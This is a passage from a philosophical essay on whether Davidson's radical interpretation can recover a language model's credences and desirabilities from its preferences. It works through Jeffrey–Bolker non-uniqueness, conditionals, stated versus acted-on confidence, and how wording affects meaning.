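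She also needs to know how much variation to ignore. If harmless rewordings of the first sentence move it by 0.3 on the fitted scale, a double negation that lands 0.2 away passes. The last sentence in the table checks for an effect of length, because it means the same as the first but is much longer. If it ranks far lower, the model's ranking probably depends on how likely the text is. She should also follow Andrews's advice and keep the model in one role throughout each set of questions, since a doctor and an investor might reasonably rank the results of the trial differently.

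To help show that the ranking is one of desirability, the experimenter can repeat the whole experiment, asking which sentence is more likely to be true. Tautologies should now rank at the top, and each disjunction above both of its parts. If the answers hardly change, the model isn't distinguishing the two questions.

She can also change the background information. Suppose the model's credence is 0.2 that the trial will show the vaccine works and 0.2 that it will show the vaccine is useless. The disjunction of the two results should rank halfway between them. If she adds that an earlier trial was a success, and the credences become 0.6 and 0.1, the disjunction should move to 0.6 / 0.7, or about 86 per cent, of the way from the bad result to the good one. A ranking could satisfy the averaging condition by accident, but it is much less likely to move this way by accident.

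### What a failure would mean

If a model failed these tests completely, Davidson would have taken that as a sign that it had no beliefs or desires. But failure in one experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the experiment detects preferences in only one way. The evidence would be stronger if the model's rankings changed unpredictably with the wording, and if its answers, advice and actions all implied different rankings.

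A failure with a clear pattern suggests instead that she has detected something else, such as credence or string probability, or that the model takes "or" as an offer. She can check whether the model understands the words by asking it directly whether "The trial shows that the vaccine works" follows from its double negation. If it answers correctly but still ranks the two sentences far apart, the forced choice is more likely at fault than the model's grasp of "not", and she should try another procedure.

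The failures might also be the kind that people make. We would expect these to be small, to occur mostly when the sentences are nearly equal in value or are awkward and contain several negations, and to become rarer when the model has time to reason. Davidson and Suppes's music students made such errors when choosing between records that were too similar, and nobody concluded that the students had no preferences about music. The principle of charity allows some errors, but Davidson didn't say how many. Near-ties are a greater problem for models than for the students, because models' answers depend most on the position of the options when the options are nearly tied, and the method uses near-ties to compare credences.

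## Do coherent preferences fix one set of credences and desirabilities?

Many different sets of credences produce exactly the same ranking, so an interpreter can't read a single set off a speaker's ranking. This is true even if she knows all the logical words and the ranking passes every test, with no circles, "or" sentences where they should be, and all tautologies ranked equally. Davidson accepted this, but the sets can differ much more than his comparison with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales suggests.

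### One ranking, two mothers

A woman's son takes his driving test on the day her football team plays in a final. She thinks each event is as likely to go well as badly and sees no connection between them, so her credence in each of the four combinations is 0.25. She cares about both results, but more about the test. The second and third columns give her credences and desirabilities, with the desirability of a tautology set to 0.

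| What happens | Credence | Desirability | New credence | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He passes and the team wins | 0.25 | 2 | 0.375 | 1.33 |
| He passes and the team loses | 0.25 | 1 | 0.3125 | 0.8 |
| He fails and the team wins | 0.25 | −1 | 0.1875 | −1.33 |
| He fails and the team loses | 0.25 | −2 | 0.125 | −4 |

The last two columns come from a recipe. Pick a positive number a and another number c, and for every sentence s replace

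prob(s) by prob(s) × (c × des(s) + 1), and

des(s) by a × des(s) / (c × des(s) + 1).

Here c is 0.25 and a is 1. In the top row, the credence becomes 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 and the desirability becomes 2 / 1.5 = 1.33.

The new numbers rank every sentence, including compound sentences, just as the old ones did. For example, the desirability of "He passes or the team wins" falls from 0.67 to 0.57, and that of "The team wins" falls from 0.5 to 0.44. Bolker's notion of value, which is credence times desirability, explains why this works. The recipe adds c times a sentence's value to its credence. The values of the four combinations add up to 0, so the new credences still add up to 1. Each sentence's new value is a times its old one, so values still add up over incompatible sentences, and the desirability axiom still holds. The order stays the same because the new desirability, a × d / (c × d + 1),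 rises whenever the old desirability d does, as long as c × d + 1 stays positive.

We can read the last two columns as describing another mother. She is 69 per cent confident that her son will pass, and she dreads a day on which everything goes wrong twice as much as the first mother does. Good news is worth less to her because she half expects it, just as it is worth little to learn that a meteor won't strike when we were already almost certain it wouldn't. The two women would always give the same answer to the question "Which of these would you rather have true?"

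The formula that computes credences from desirabilities can't distinguish the two mothers, because it requires desirabilities on a known scale and the ranking doesn't provide one. For the first mother, "He passes" has a desirability of 1.5 and "He fails" has −1.5, so the formula gives a credence of 1.5 / 3 = 0.5 that he passes. For the second, the desirabilities are 1.09 and −2.4, so it gives 2.4 / 3.49 = 0.69. Both results are correct for the desirabilities used.

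In this example, every credence is positive for any value of c between −0.5 and 0.5. The mother's credence that her son passes is 0.5 + 0.75c, so it could be anywhere between 0.125 and 0.875. An interpreter who knows all her preferences can't tell from them whether she expects him to pass.

With only four combinations, there are fifteen sentences, too few to rule out still other sets of numbers. Adding sentences rules these out but leaves c free. As Rabinowicz notes, most theories of expected utility leave two free numbers, the zero and the unit, while Jeffrey's leaves four. Giving the tautology a credence of 1 and a desirability of 0 fixes two of these. Of the other two, a only changes the unit, as when we switch from metres to feet, but c changes the agent's credences.

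Some credences are the same whatever c is. If a sentence ranks equal to a tautology, c × des(s) + 1 is 1 and its credence can't change, so a coin toss that the mother doesn't care about keeps its credence of 0.5. If two sentences tie anywhere in the ranking, their credences are multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change either. That is why the interpreter could find out that the graduate thought Hull more likely than Leeds. She can't make this comparison between sentences that rank differently. For example, the first mother thinks a perfect day as likely as a disastrous one, and the second thinks it three times as likely.

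### What happens to independence

The first mother sees no connection between the driving test and the match, so her credence that her son passes and the team wins is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The second mother treats a win as a slightly bad sign for the test. Her credence is 0.6875 that he passes and 0.5625 that the team wins, but her credence that both happen is 0.375, which is less than the product, 0.387. If she learned that the team had won, her credence that he passes would fall from 0.688 to 0.667.

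For other values of c, the product exceeds the joint credence by 0.1875 × c², which is 0 only when c is 0. So exactly one of the sets of credences the recipe produces makes the two results independent, and the ranking doesn't distinguish it from the others. This is an instance of a result Isaac Levi proved. In Rabinowicz's account, if two sentences are independent on one admissible set of credences, there are infinitely many other admissible sets on which they aren't.

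The exception is when one of the sentences is about the coin toss and the mother cares about her son's test to the same degree whichever way the coin lands. The recipe then multiplies both the joint credence and the product by the same factor, so the test and the coin remain independent on every version of her beliefs. An interpreter can therefore find some independent pairs from preferences alone, but only where the agent doesn't care whether one of the sentences is true. These sentences are the least useful for Davidson's purposes, because he wanted to know whether the agent takes a patter on the roof as evidence of rain, which people usually care about.

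### Agents with no best and no worst

The credences are unique if the agent's desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, because c must then be 0. If c were 0.01, any sentence with a desirability below −100 would get a negative credence. With a smaller positive c, the threshold is lower, but some sentence always falls below it because desirabilities have no lower limit. Negative values of c fail in the same way because there is no upper limit.

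An agent can satisfy this condition and still be coherent if her credence in the extreme outcomes shrinks fast enough to keep the total value finite. But a language model can't satisfy it, because it can compare only finitely many sentences, and one of them must rank last.

Coherent preferences might still come close enough to fixing one set. If the best sentence is worth M and the worst is worth −m, c must lie between −1/M and 1/m. If the mother's ranking also included a sentence worth 100 and one worth −100, c would lie between −0.01 and 0.01, and her credence that her son passes would lie between 0.4925 and 0.5075. Adding a few extreme outcomes therefore restricts the credences of ordinary ones to a narrow range. A researcher could perhaps do this with a language model, since the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used already include a devastating asteroid.

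She would have to measure how extreme the model's highest and lowest desirabilities are, and counting its answers won't show this when every answer is the same. She could instead look for ties, for example between a sentence of middling desirability and a disjunction in which the asteroid is weighted by how likely the model thinks it is. Her estimate would then depend on how the model ranks sentences with credence close to 0, where a small ranking error changes the estimate a lot.

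### Turning the picture

We can draw each sentence as an arrow from the origin of a graph, with credence on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical. The tautology is an arrow of length 1 along the horizontal axis. "He passes and the team wins" goes 0.25 across and 0.5 up, and "He passes and the team loses" goes 0.25 across and 0.25 up. Adding these two arrows gives the arrow for "He passes", which goes 0.5 across and 0.75 up. An arrow's slope is the sentence's value divided by its credence, which is its desirability. The preferred of two sentences is the one with the steeper arrow.

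If we turn the whole graph clockwise by 14 degrees, all the arrows turn together, so the steepest is still the steepest. But the turn changes each arrow's horizontal extent, which represented the credence. After we rescale the graph so that the tautology again has a credence of 1 and a desirability of 0, the credences are those of the second mother. Writers who use this picture call the change a Jeffrey–Bolker rotation.

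The picture also shows the limits on c. The steepest arrows for the first mother point 63.4 degrees up and 63.4 degrees down. If we turn the graph by more than 26.6 degrees, one of them points to the left, which would mean a negative credence. If her desirabilities had no limits, some arrows would be as close to vertical as we like in both directions, so any turn would make some credence negative.

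*Probability is real and value is complex* connects this freedom to the kind of evidence Jeffrey's theory uses. It argues that comparing two events is fairly easy, but comparing complete descriptions of the world is nearly impossible. Jeffrey's agent only needs preferences that relate to her present beliefs. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the probabilities are given as part of the gambles, so the problem doesn't arise.

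Offering the mothers a gamble shows what their method would add. Each mother chooses between a day on which the son passes and the team loses, and a gamble that gives her a perfect day if she wins and a disastrous one if she loses. The first mother is indifferent when the chance of winning is 0.75, since 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. The second is indifferent when it is 0.9. Offering the gamble with stated odds tells them apart, but only if the interpreter knows that they believe the odds. Otherwise she can apply the recipe to the gamble as well. She can describe a woman who is indifferent at a stated 0.75 as the second mother, and say that she believes the chance is 0.9.

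An informal proposal would use two language models, one whose string probabilities represent credence and another whose string probabilities represent value. A text's desirability would be the second probability divided by the first, and its logarithm would be the second log probability minus the first. The pair would be trained from an early stage because, according to the proposal, a model trained on ordinary text learns something between credence and value.

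Since a string probability can't be negative, the designers would first have to add a constant to every desirability. If we add 3 to those of the first mother, they become 5, 4, 2 and 1. Multiplying by her credences and dividing by the total gives 0.417, 0.333, 0.167 and 0.083, the same credences that the recipe produces with c at one third. The numbers in the value model are therefore another admissible set of credences for the same woman, and so is any mixture of the two models. The pair would store a ranking neatly, but the designers would be the ones deciding that the first model represents her beliefs. String probability also doesn't behave like credence, since people write about murder more often than breathing, so the designers would have to make it do so.

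### More evidence: comparative belief and conditionals

One remedy is to start from two attitudes instead of one. Joyce (1999) proved a theorem in Bolker's style that takes as basic both how probable the agent thinks things are under a supposition and what the agent prefers under a supposition. He wanted a common foundation for evidential decision theory, which values an act by the news it brings, and causal decision theory, which values an act by what it causes. The extra attitude also solves the problem with c.

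Very little extra evidence is needed to fix c or narrow its range. The mother's credence that a coin lands heads is fixed at 0.5 because she doesn't care about the coin. If she thinks her son's passing and the coin's landing heads are equally likely, c is 0 and she is the first mother. If she thinks his passing is more likely than heads on one toss, but less likely than at least one head in two tosses, her credence that he passes is between 0.5 and 0.75 and c is between 0 and one third. Comparisons with more tosses narrow the range further.

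The drawback for Davidson is that the interpreter has to detect a second attitude, thinking one sentence more likely to be true than another. This attitude is as extensional as preferring one sentence true to another, so it wouldn't make the method circular. But it lacks the direct connection with action that drew Davidson to preference.

In 1998 the philosopher Richard Bradley proved that preferences alone can fix a unique set of credences if the ranked sentences include conditionals, such as "If the team wins, he passes". His theorem assumes that the credence of a conditional is the conditional probability of its second part given its first. The preferences also fix the desirabilities, except for the choice of zero and unit.

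The two mothers' preferences differ once we include a conditional. Suppose each mother hears that if the team wins, her son passes. This doesn't change her credence that the team wins, and it tells her nothing new about what happens if it loses. So for the first mother the conditional is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.75, where −0.5 is the desirability of the team's losing. For the second it is worth 0.5625 × 1.33 + 0.4375 × (−0.57) = 0.5. The first mother therefore ranks it above "He passes or the team wins", which is worth 0.67 to her, while the second ranks it below that sentence, which is worth 0.57 to her.

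This works only if the conditional isn't the truth-functional "if", which Davidson's interpreter can find once she has "not both". The truth-functional conditional is true whenever the team doesn't win or he passes. It has a desirability of 0.33 for the first mother and 0.31 for the second, and it holds the same place in both rankings. The interpreter would have to find the other "if" among phrases that Davidson's test wasn't meant to tell apart. David Lewis also proved in 1976 that, apart from trivial cases, no sentence with ordinary truth conditions can have the credence Bradley's conditionals need for every coherent set of credences. So conditionals can't just be added to the other sentences in Jeffrey's algebra. A researcher studying a language model can write "if" in English, but she would be relying on the model to read it in one particular way. None of the experiments on models' preferences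 described here used conditionals.

### Credences stated separately

With a language model, the obvious remedy is to ask for a credence. One is enough to fix c, provided the agent isn't indifferent to the sentence. Suppose the interpreter has worked out the first mother's numbers from the ranking, and the woman then says she is 68.75 per cent sure her son will pass. Dividing 0.6875 by the first mother's credence of 0.5 gives 1.375, so c × 1.5 + 1 must be 1.375, and c is 0.25.

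If she states another credence, we can check whether her statements fit her preferences. If she says 56.25 per cent for the team, c is again 0.25, and they fit. If she says 40 per cent, c would have to be −0.4, and no single set of credences fits both her statements and her ranking. Nobody seems to have run this check on a model, but several groups have tested whether models' stated credences fit the models' choices.

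Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about events beyond their training data. They then showed each model the odds on a prediction market, gave it an imaginary $100 and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that had given an event a 70 per cent chance should have bet on it if the market odds implied 50 per cent. No model's bets matched the side favoured by its stated credence more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side in most cases. Seeing the market odds might have changed the models' credences, but a model that moves only part of the way towards the market should still bet on the same side, though less.

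The models had the skill to bet correctly, since six of the seven always bet on the correct side when the event was a fair coin toss. The direction of each model's bets was also fairly consistent, correlating at about 90 per cent between prompts that gave it different attitudes to money. So something stable seems to have guided the bets, though not the number the model stated.

In another of Pal and colleagues' experiments, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. Low confidence made most of them somewhat more likely to search, but for some models, under some measures of confidence, there was almost no relation. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when its stated confidence is 70 per cent. Across the experiments, calibration correlated at only 0.17 with acting on stated confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*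 (2026) found the same gap between stated confidence and action when models could decline to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, a model should answer only when it is more than 90 per cent sure. The models' stated confidence was informative enough to support a good policy for when to answer, but they mostly kept answering when the penalties were high.

The models might still have been using their stated credences, but imperfectly. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to allow for this in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, which also circulated as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They used the same models and illnesses as in their study of costs, and again collected probabilities and decisions in separate sessions. They assumed nothing about what the models wanted, and allowed for random error.

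The main test checks whether a model's decisions reflect information that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model says 30 per cent for each of 100 patients and diagnoses 40 of them. If the 30 per cent reflected everything the model took into account, the illness should be about as common among the 40 as among the other 60. If 18 of the 40 turn out to be ill and only 12 of the 60, the model was responding to something it hadn't reported. All 16 combinations of model and illness failed this test, and correcting the probabilities for calibration didn't help. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout and 5 or 6 per cent for the others.

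Another test is whether decisions shift steadily as the stated probability rises, as they must if the model is weighing fixed losses. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. In six, the evidence was compatible with no shift at some steps, and in one, Llama on childhood fever, the decisions moved in the wrong direction.

A model could pass both tests and still have credences other than those it states. If it behaves as if a missed illness were four times as bad as a false alarm, it should diagnose whenever it reports odds of illness better than 1 to 4. A model that believes the odds are twice what it reports, and that a missed illness is only twice as bad as a false alarm, would diagnose exactly the same patients. It would also pass both tests, because the odds it believes rise and fall with the odds it reports. This is the problem of the two mothers in a clinic, and Yamin and colleagues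 can't rule it out because they deliberately leave the costs open.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) closed this gap by stating the payoffs in the prompt. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked three questions about probability and 13 that called for a decision. In some prompts they told the model to act if the probability was above 20 per cent, in others they said that a miss was four times as bad as a false alarm, and in others they offered a bet that gained 4 points or lost 1. Anyone who maximises expected points should make the same decision in all three.

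For the most capable models, one hidden number per case, standing for the model's belief, predicted all 16 answers well. When two cases led to different answers, predictions from this number put them in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Adding a second hidden number for each case didn't improve the predictions. For the best models, the probability they stated in answer to one question was over 90 per cent as good a predictor as the number inferred from all the other answers. Weaker models' answers were less orderly, and these models often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the action as a bet.

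This result is much more favorable to stated credences than Pal and colleagues' results. The most likely reason is that the models are newer, since the strongest in Smolin and Wilder's study was GPT-5.6 Terra. But the tasks were also easier to do coherently because the prompts supplied the payoffs, so the models' own desires played little part. Davidson's interpreter has to combine a model's credences with that model's own desirabilities, and Smolin and Wilder's result doesn't show that the two fit together.

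Smolin and Wilder's study also suggests that the researcher should collect preferences and credences in the same conversation. They had two models reason about a case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had started with. If the researcher collects preferences and credences in separate sessions, the preferences may be based on different beliefs from the ones she measured.

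A stated number may also measure something other than credence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer a question, report their confidence, and then decide whether to commit to the answer or abstain. The reports were more closely related to the decision than to whether the answer was right. Willingness to commit depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. If a model's report reflects its willingness to commit, a researcher who used the report to fix c would be treating a number partly determined by desirability as a measure of credence alone.

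### Is the description true of the agent?

Even if the researcher fixes c and finds credences and desirabilities that reproduce all of a model's choices, a sceptic can reply that she has shown only that the model can be described this way. If someone printed a list of every answer the first mother would give, the list would rank sentences exactly as the mother does. The theorem would therefore assign it the mother's credences and desirabilities, but nobody would conclude that the list believes anything.

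The philosopher Lyle Zynda made a related point in 2000. Instead of credences from 0 to 1, we could give the mother degrees of belief from 1 to 10 by multiplying each credence by 9 and adding 1, so her 0.5 becomes 5.5. These numbers don't add up as probabilities do, but they account for all the same preferences if we subtract 1 and divide by 9 before combining them with desirabilities. The two descriptions carry the same information, and the theorem doesn't show why the mother's real degrees of belief, if she has any, should be the ones that obey the laws of probability.

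In *Do LLMs have beliefs*, Wilder supports the sceptic by arguing that one can rationalise any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences. He sees no way to avoid judging an agent against some standard of what it would be reasonable to believe in its circumstances. Davidson would have agreed, since charity is such a standard. For him, all an agent needed to have beliefs was to fit the pattern and respond to events as a believer would. The printed list doesn't respond to events, since its answers stay the same after the team has lost.

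Smolin and Wilder adopt the view of Goldstein and his fellow philosopher Harvey Lederman that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. This makes the sceptic's complaint partly testable. Anyone can fit a description to choices already made, but Smolin and Wilder fitted theirs to two ways of posing a decision, or to two areas, and predicted the answers for the third. The predictions remained accurate for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

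But the two mothers make the same choice between any two sentences that contain no conditionals, so predicting those choices can't show which description is true of a woman. If only one is, the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the bets she accepts at odds she trusts. With a language model, a researcher could also look for the difference in the internal computations that produce its answers.

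## How do meaning and credence become entangled?

A credence in a sentence doesn't show which proposition a speaker believes. Suppose a researcher knows a model's credence in every English sentence, and that its credence in "Biscuits are usually served with gravy" is 0.7. In Britain, a biscuit is small, crisp and usually sweet. In the United States, it is a soft roll, much like a scone, that people often eat with gravy. The credence would be 0.7 whether the model uses the word as Britons do and has a strange false belief, or uses it as Americans do and has a roughly true one.

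*Are language models rational?* (2024) assigns credences to propositions, but the researcher's 0.7 is attached to a string of words, and she still has to work out which proposition the string expresses. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a radical interpreter wants to know a subject's beliefs both as the subject could express them in its own language and as we could express them in ours. When the subject is a model that writes fluent English, the interpreter may be tempted to treat its sentences as our own description of what it believes.

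### One sentence, two readings

The researcher can look at the model's credences in related sentences. The figures here are invented.

| Sentence | Model's credence | True of British biscuits? | True of American biscuits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biscuits are usually served with gravy | 0.7 | No | Roughly |
| Biscuits are soft in the middle | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| People dunk biscuits in tea | 0.1 | Yes | No |
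| A custard cream is a biscuit | 0.15 | Yes | No |
| A chocolate chip cookie is a biscuit | 0.1 | Yes | No |
| Biscuits contain flour | 0.98 | Yes | Yes |

The model's average credence in the truth about these six matters is 0.29 on the British reading and 0.87 on the American reading, so charity favours the American reading. Davidson thought an interpreter should care more about agreeing with the speaker on general regularities than on single cases, and more about agreeing on what anyone can observe than on what people have to infer. The sentences in the table are generalities about food that anyone can buy, so the British reading attributes errors to the model where Davidson least wanted them.

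Conditional credences also help separate meaning from credence. Suppose a cloth covers something on a plate, and the model gives a credence of 0.3 to "It is a biscuit", 0.4 to "It snaps when you break it" and 0.02 to both together. Its credence that the thing is a biscuit is 0.02 / 0.4 = 0.05 given that it snaps, and 0.28 / 0.6, or about 0.47, given that it doesn't. The model therefore treats snapping as strong evidence against something's being a biscuit, which makes sense if "biscuit" means a soft roll but not if it means a British biscuit.

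This reasoning assumes that the model's conditional credences fit its other credences. If it gives x a credence of a, and gives y a credence of k on the supposition that x is true, then its credence in y must lie between a × k and a × k + (1 − a). For the thing on the plate, the range is 0.02 to 0.62, which includes 0.3. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) derives the exact conditions for a pair of statements that may each be true, false or neither. Even if every pair passes the test, the credences may not all fit together. A model might give 0.5 to each of "It is a biscuit", "It is a scone" and "It is a cracker", and treat any two as incompatible. Each pair passes the test, but the three credences add up to 1.5, which is more than the maximum of 1.

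*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared base models from five families and found that larger and more capable models updated their credences more consistently with Bayes' theorem.

A determined interpreter can still keep the British reading by claiming that the model means by "biscuit" what Britons mean, but falsely believes that the things Britons call biscuits are soft, savoury rolls. She needs to attribute only this one odd belief, because the other errors in the table follow from it. To test her claim, she could tell the model that the things Britons call biscuits are crisp and sweet. If she is right, the model should correct its belief, and its credence in the gravy sentence should fall sharply. If it uses the word as Americans do, it should learn only how Britons talk, and its credence should stay near 0.7. But even if the credence stays there, she can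 say that the model didn't believe her.

She could also change the meanings of other words. If "gravy" means tea, the model has a true belief about British biscuits. But the model also accepts "Gravy is made from meat juices", so she must say it believes tea comes from meat, unless "meat" means leaves. Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, quotes Davidson's remark that the concept of belief exists to "take up the slack" between the sentences people hold true and those that are true. No single sentence will refute the British reading, but to keep it she must attribute more and more false beliefs to the model or reinterpret more words.

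### Grams and ounces

Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, discusses an example of Davidson's in which two readings fit all the evidence an interpreter could collect. A speaker calls something green when the interpreter expected her to call it blue. He can keep his translation of "green" and conclude that she made a mistake, or he can decide that her word also covers the blues nearest to green, in which case she is right. If he asks, she will say that by "green" she means green, and he can translate that answer either way too.

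In the 1980 essay, Davidson wrote that this kind of indeterminacy is no more troublesome than the fact that we can weigh things in grams or ounces. A shopkeeper who labels a packet "454 grams" and one who labels it "16 ounces" agree about its weight. Elsewhere in *Problems of Rationality*, he explains that we use our own sentences to keep track of other people's thoughts, much as we use numbers to keep track of lengths. A speaker can have a belief without having the interpreter's sentence in her head, just as a stick can have a length without having a number inside it.

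The model has made a mistake on one biscuit reading but not on the other. The same thing can happen in measurement. A thermometer that shows 68 on a mild day is accurate if the scale is Fahrenheit and badly wrong if it is Celsius. Someone can accept either description, as long as she doesn't combine the scale from one with the judgment about accuracy from the other.

Ian Hacking objected that two rival theories of a speaker's language would contradict each other. If "Alpha is a gavagai" is true if and only if Alpha is a rabbit, and also if and only if Alpha is a squirrel, then Alpha is a rabbit if and only if it is a squirrel, which is false. Davidson replied that truth is relative to a language, so we can take the same utterance to belong to either of two languages if we adjust the rest of our theory of the speaker.

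Lepore and Ludwig answer that we could state both theories about the speaker without mentioning a language, and the contradiction would return. They also argue that if both theories fit the speaker's language equally well, that language would have to be identical to two different languages. Gross thinks this last argument misses the point, because if it is indeterminate what a person's words mean, and a language is partly defined by what its words mean, then it is also indeterminate which language the person speaks.

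Lepore and Ludwig appeal to the interpreter's knowledge of her own words. She knows that "rabbit" and "squirrel" aren't synonyms in English, so she can't accept both that "Alpha is a gavagai" means that Alpha is a rabbit and that it means that Alpha is a squirrel. From her point of view, one theory must be wrong, even if she can never find out which. Davidson thought there was nothing more to find out in such cases. Ellis explains that, for Davidson, each surviving theory captures everything there is to capture about the speaker. Ellis finds little support for this view in Davidson's work, because the arguments from radical interpretation already assume it.

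In a reply to commentators on his book with Lepore, Ludwig explains what the measurement analogy would need. Numbers have more structure than the temperatures we describe with them. Zero has special properties, but the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales don't use them, so we can assign zero to any temperature. An interpreter could have the same freedom if her language drew distinctions that the speaker's didn't. But Davidson's method ought to work for every speaker, including one whose language is as rich as the interpreter's.

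Gross asks why the measuring structure always has to be richer. Two endless fences with identical, evenly spaced posts are equally rich, yet their posts can be paired in many ways. But this works only because the posts are all alike. "Biscuit", "gravy" and "tea" have different connections to other words and to things people can see, so an interpreter who changes the meaning assigned to one has to change many others, and will usually end up attributing mistakes.

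Davidson's analogy therefore fits some cases better than others. It matters little whether a speaker's "green" includes a few bluish shades, so we can treat the two descriptions like measurements in grams and ounces. But a few more questions will normally make one reading of "biscuit" far more plausible than the other. A researcher studying a model will more often have too little evidence than face a choice that no evidence could settle.

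### How desirabilities affect meanings

So far, we have assumed that the credences are fixed. But as the two mothers' example showed, preferences don't determine the number c, so they don't determine how strongly one sentence supports another. Davidson's interpreter needs these relations of support to interpret words for things that people can't directly observe.

Suppose a gardener describes soil as "prell", a word the interpreter doesn't know. The interpreter already understands her sentences about leaves. The middle columns of the table show one set of credences and desirabilities that fits the gardener's preferences. The last two columns show another set that also fits them, obtained by the same method as before with c = 0.4 and a = 1.

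| What the gardener may find | Credence | Desirability | New credence | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark leaves, prell soil | 0.3 | 2 | 0.54 | 1.11 |
| Dark leaves, soil not prell | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Pale leaves, prell soil | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Pale leaves, soil not prell | 0.3 | −2 | 0.06 | −10 |

With the original credences, dark leaves raise the gardener's credence that the soil is prell from 0.5 to 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, so "prell" might mean "rich". With the new credences, dark leaves lower it very slightly, from 0.74 to 0.54 / 0.74 = 0.73. The interpreter would then have reason to drop "rich" and try a meaning that has little to do with leaf colour, such as "easy to dig". A gardener would be glad of either kind of soil, so the desirability of prell soil doesn't show which meaning is right.

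The interpreter also can't tell which account is right by watching the gardener learn. Once the gardener has seen that the leaves are dark, her credence that the soil is prell should be 0.6 on one account and 0.73 on the other, but both accounts predict the same preferences. So the interpreter's decision about how much the gardener dreads a poor garden affects what the interpreter takes "prell" to mean.

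The biscuit sentences probably avoid this problem, because few speakers care whether biscuits go with gravy. The words most at risk are those for things speakers care about, such as "infected", "safe" or "fair".

If the gardener says she is 74 per cent sure that the soil is prell, her stated credence would again fix c, at 0.4, provided that she and the interpreter mean the same thing by "74 per cent". Smolin and Wilder give a reason to check this. A model might say that an event has a 60 per cent chance but reject a bet on it at two to one, which is a good bet for anyone who thinks the chance is better than a third. They found that, in less capable models, such mismatched answers could sometimes express a single hidden belief on different scales. If the gardener's "74 per cent" expresses a credence of 0.5, c is 0, and "prell" again seems to mean "rich". The interpreter needs a credence to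 fix the desirabilities, but she can't get one from the gardener's words without knowing what some of them mean.

### Two wordings of the same thing

A model may also rank two sentences differently when the researcher would give them the same meaning. Psychologists call one version of this a framing effect. If a disease threatens 600 people, "Two hundred people will be saved" and "Four hundred people will die" seem to describe the same result, but a model may rank the first well above the second.

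The model's ranking of the two sentences about the disease fits two explanations. If the sentences mean the same thing to the model, its preferences are incoherent. But the model could be reading the numbers as minimums, as people usually do with "You need two witnesses." One sentence then means that at least 200 people will live and the other that at least 400 will die, and the model is right to prefer the first.

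Buchanan and Foster's requirement that an option's value not depend on its label is an easier case, because "A" and "B" mean nothing apart from the options they stand for. With whole sentences, someone has to judge whether the meaning has changed. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) reasons that if a model assigns different values to two sentences with the same structure and synonymous words, it must be sensitive to something besides structure and word meaning. This argument depends on knowing which words are synonyms for the model. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), which tests how benchmark scores vary with wording, used another language model to choose the synonyms. Its choices may be a good guide to ordinary English, but they don't show what the words mean to the model under test.

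Logical words create the same difficulty. *DeFrame* (2026) reviews findings published between 2021 and 2024 that models often misinterpret negation and struggle to infer "B is A" from "A is B". If a model accepted "Cicero is Tully" but doubted "Tully is Cicero", the interpreter could conclude either that its "is" doesn't express identity, or that it does and the model has missed an obvious consequence.

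### What happens when researchers reword a choice

Ordinary paraphrases don't seem to change models' choices much. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) rephrased the part of a clinical case that describes what matters to the patient and asked three frontier models to choose between two courses of action, ten times for each version. On average, fewer than 9 per cent of the answers differed from the model's usual choice, however heavy the rewording. When the original question was repeated unchanged, 3 per cent differed, and the gap between the two figures was not statistically reliable. Reversing the content, so that a patient who had preferred treatment A now preferred treatment B, changed the answers much more often. Without this control, the paraphrase result could have meant that the models were ignoring the descriptions.

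*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) had similar results with choices such as whether to get a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. The researchers kept only paraphrases that passed checks on meaning, constraints and natural English. Four models' choices on 262 prompts showed no reliable shift with rewording. The researchers note that this doesn't show that models are unaffected by rewording in general.

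*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) gives a less reassuring result for choices between countries. An alternative wording significantly changed 10 per cent of comparisons, while changing the setting in which the model was deployed significantly changed 37 per cent. The researchers describe paraphrasing as incidental noise by comparison. But when they measured where each country ranked on each trait, the alternative wording made a significant difference in 34 per cent of cases, which is a lot for Davidson's method because it depends on exact ties.

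Larger changes in emphasis can have much bigger effects. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem that set the individual's interest against the group's. The models chose option B 4.3 per cent of the time in one version and 68.8 per cent in the other. This could be severe incoherence, but it could also come from different expectations about how others will vote, which can affect how an individual should vote. A version that emphasises cooperation may make a model expect more cooperation, while one that emphasises personal risk may make it expect less. The model could then mean the same by both versions and have consistent values, with only its credences about the other voters changing.

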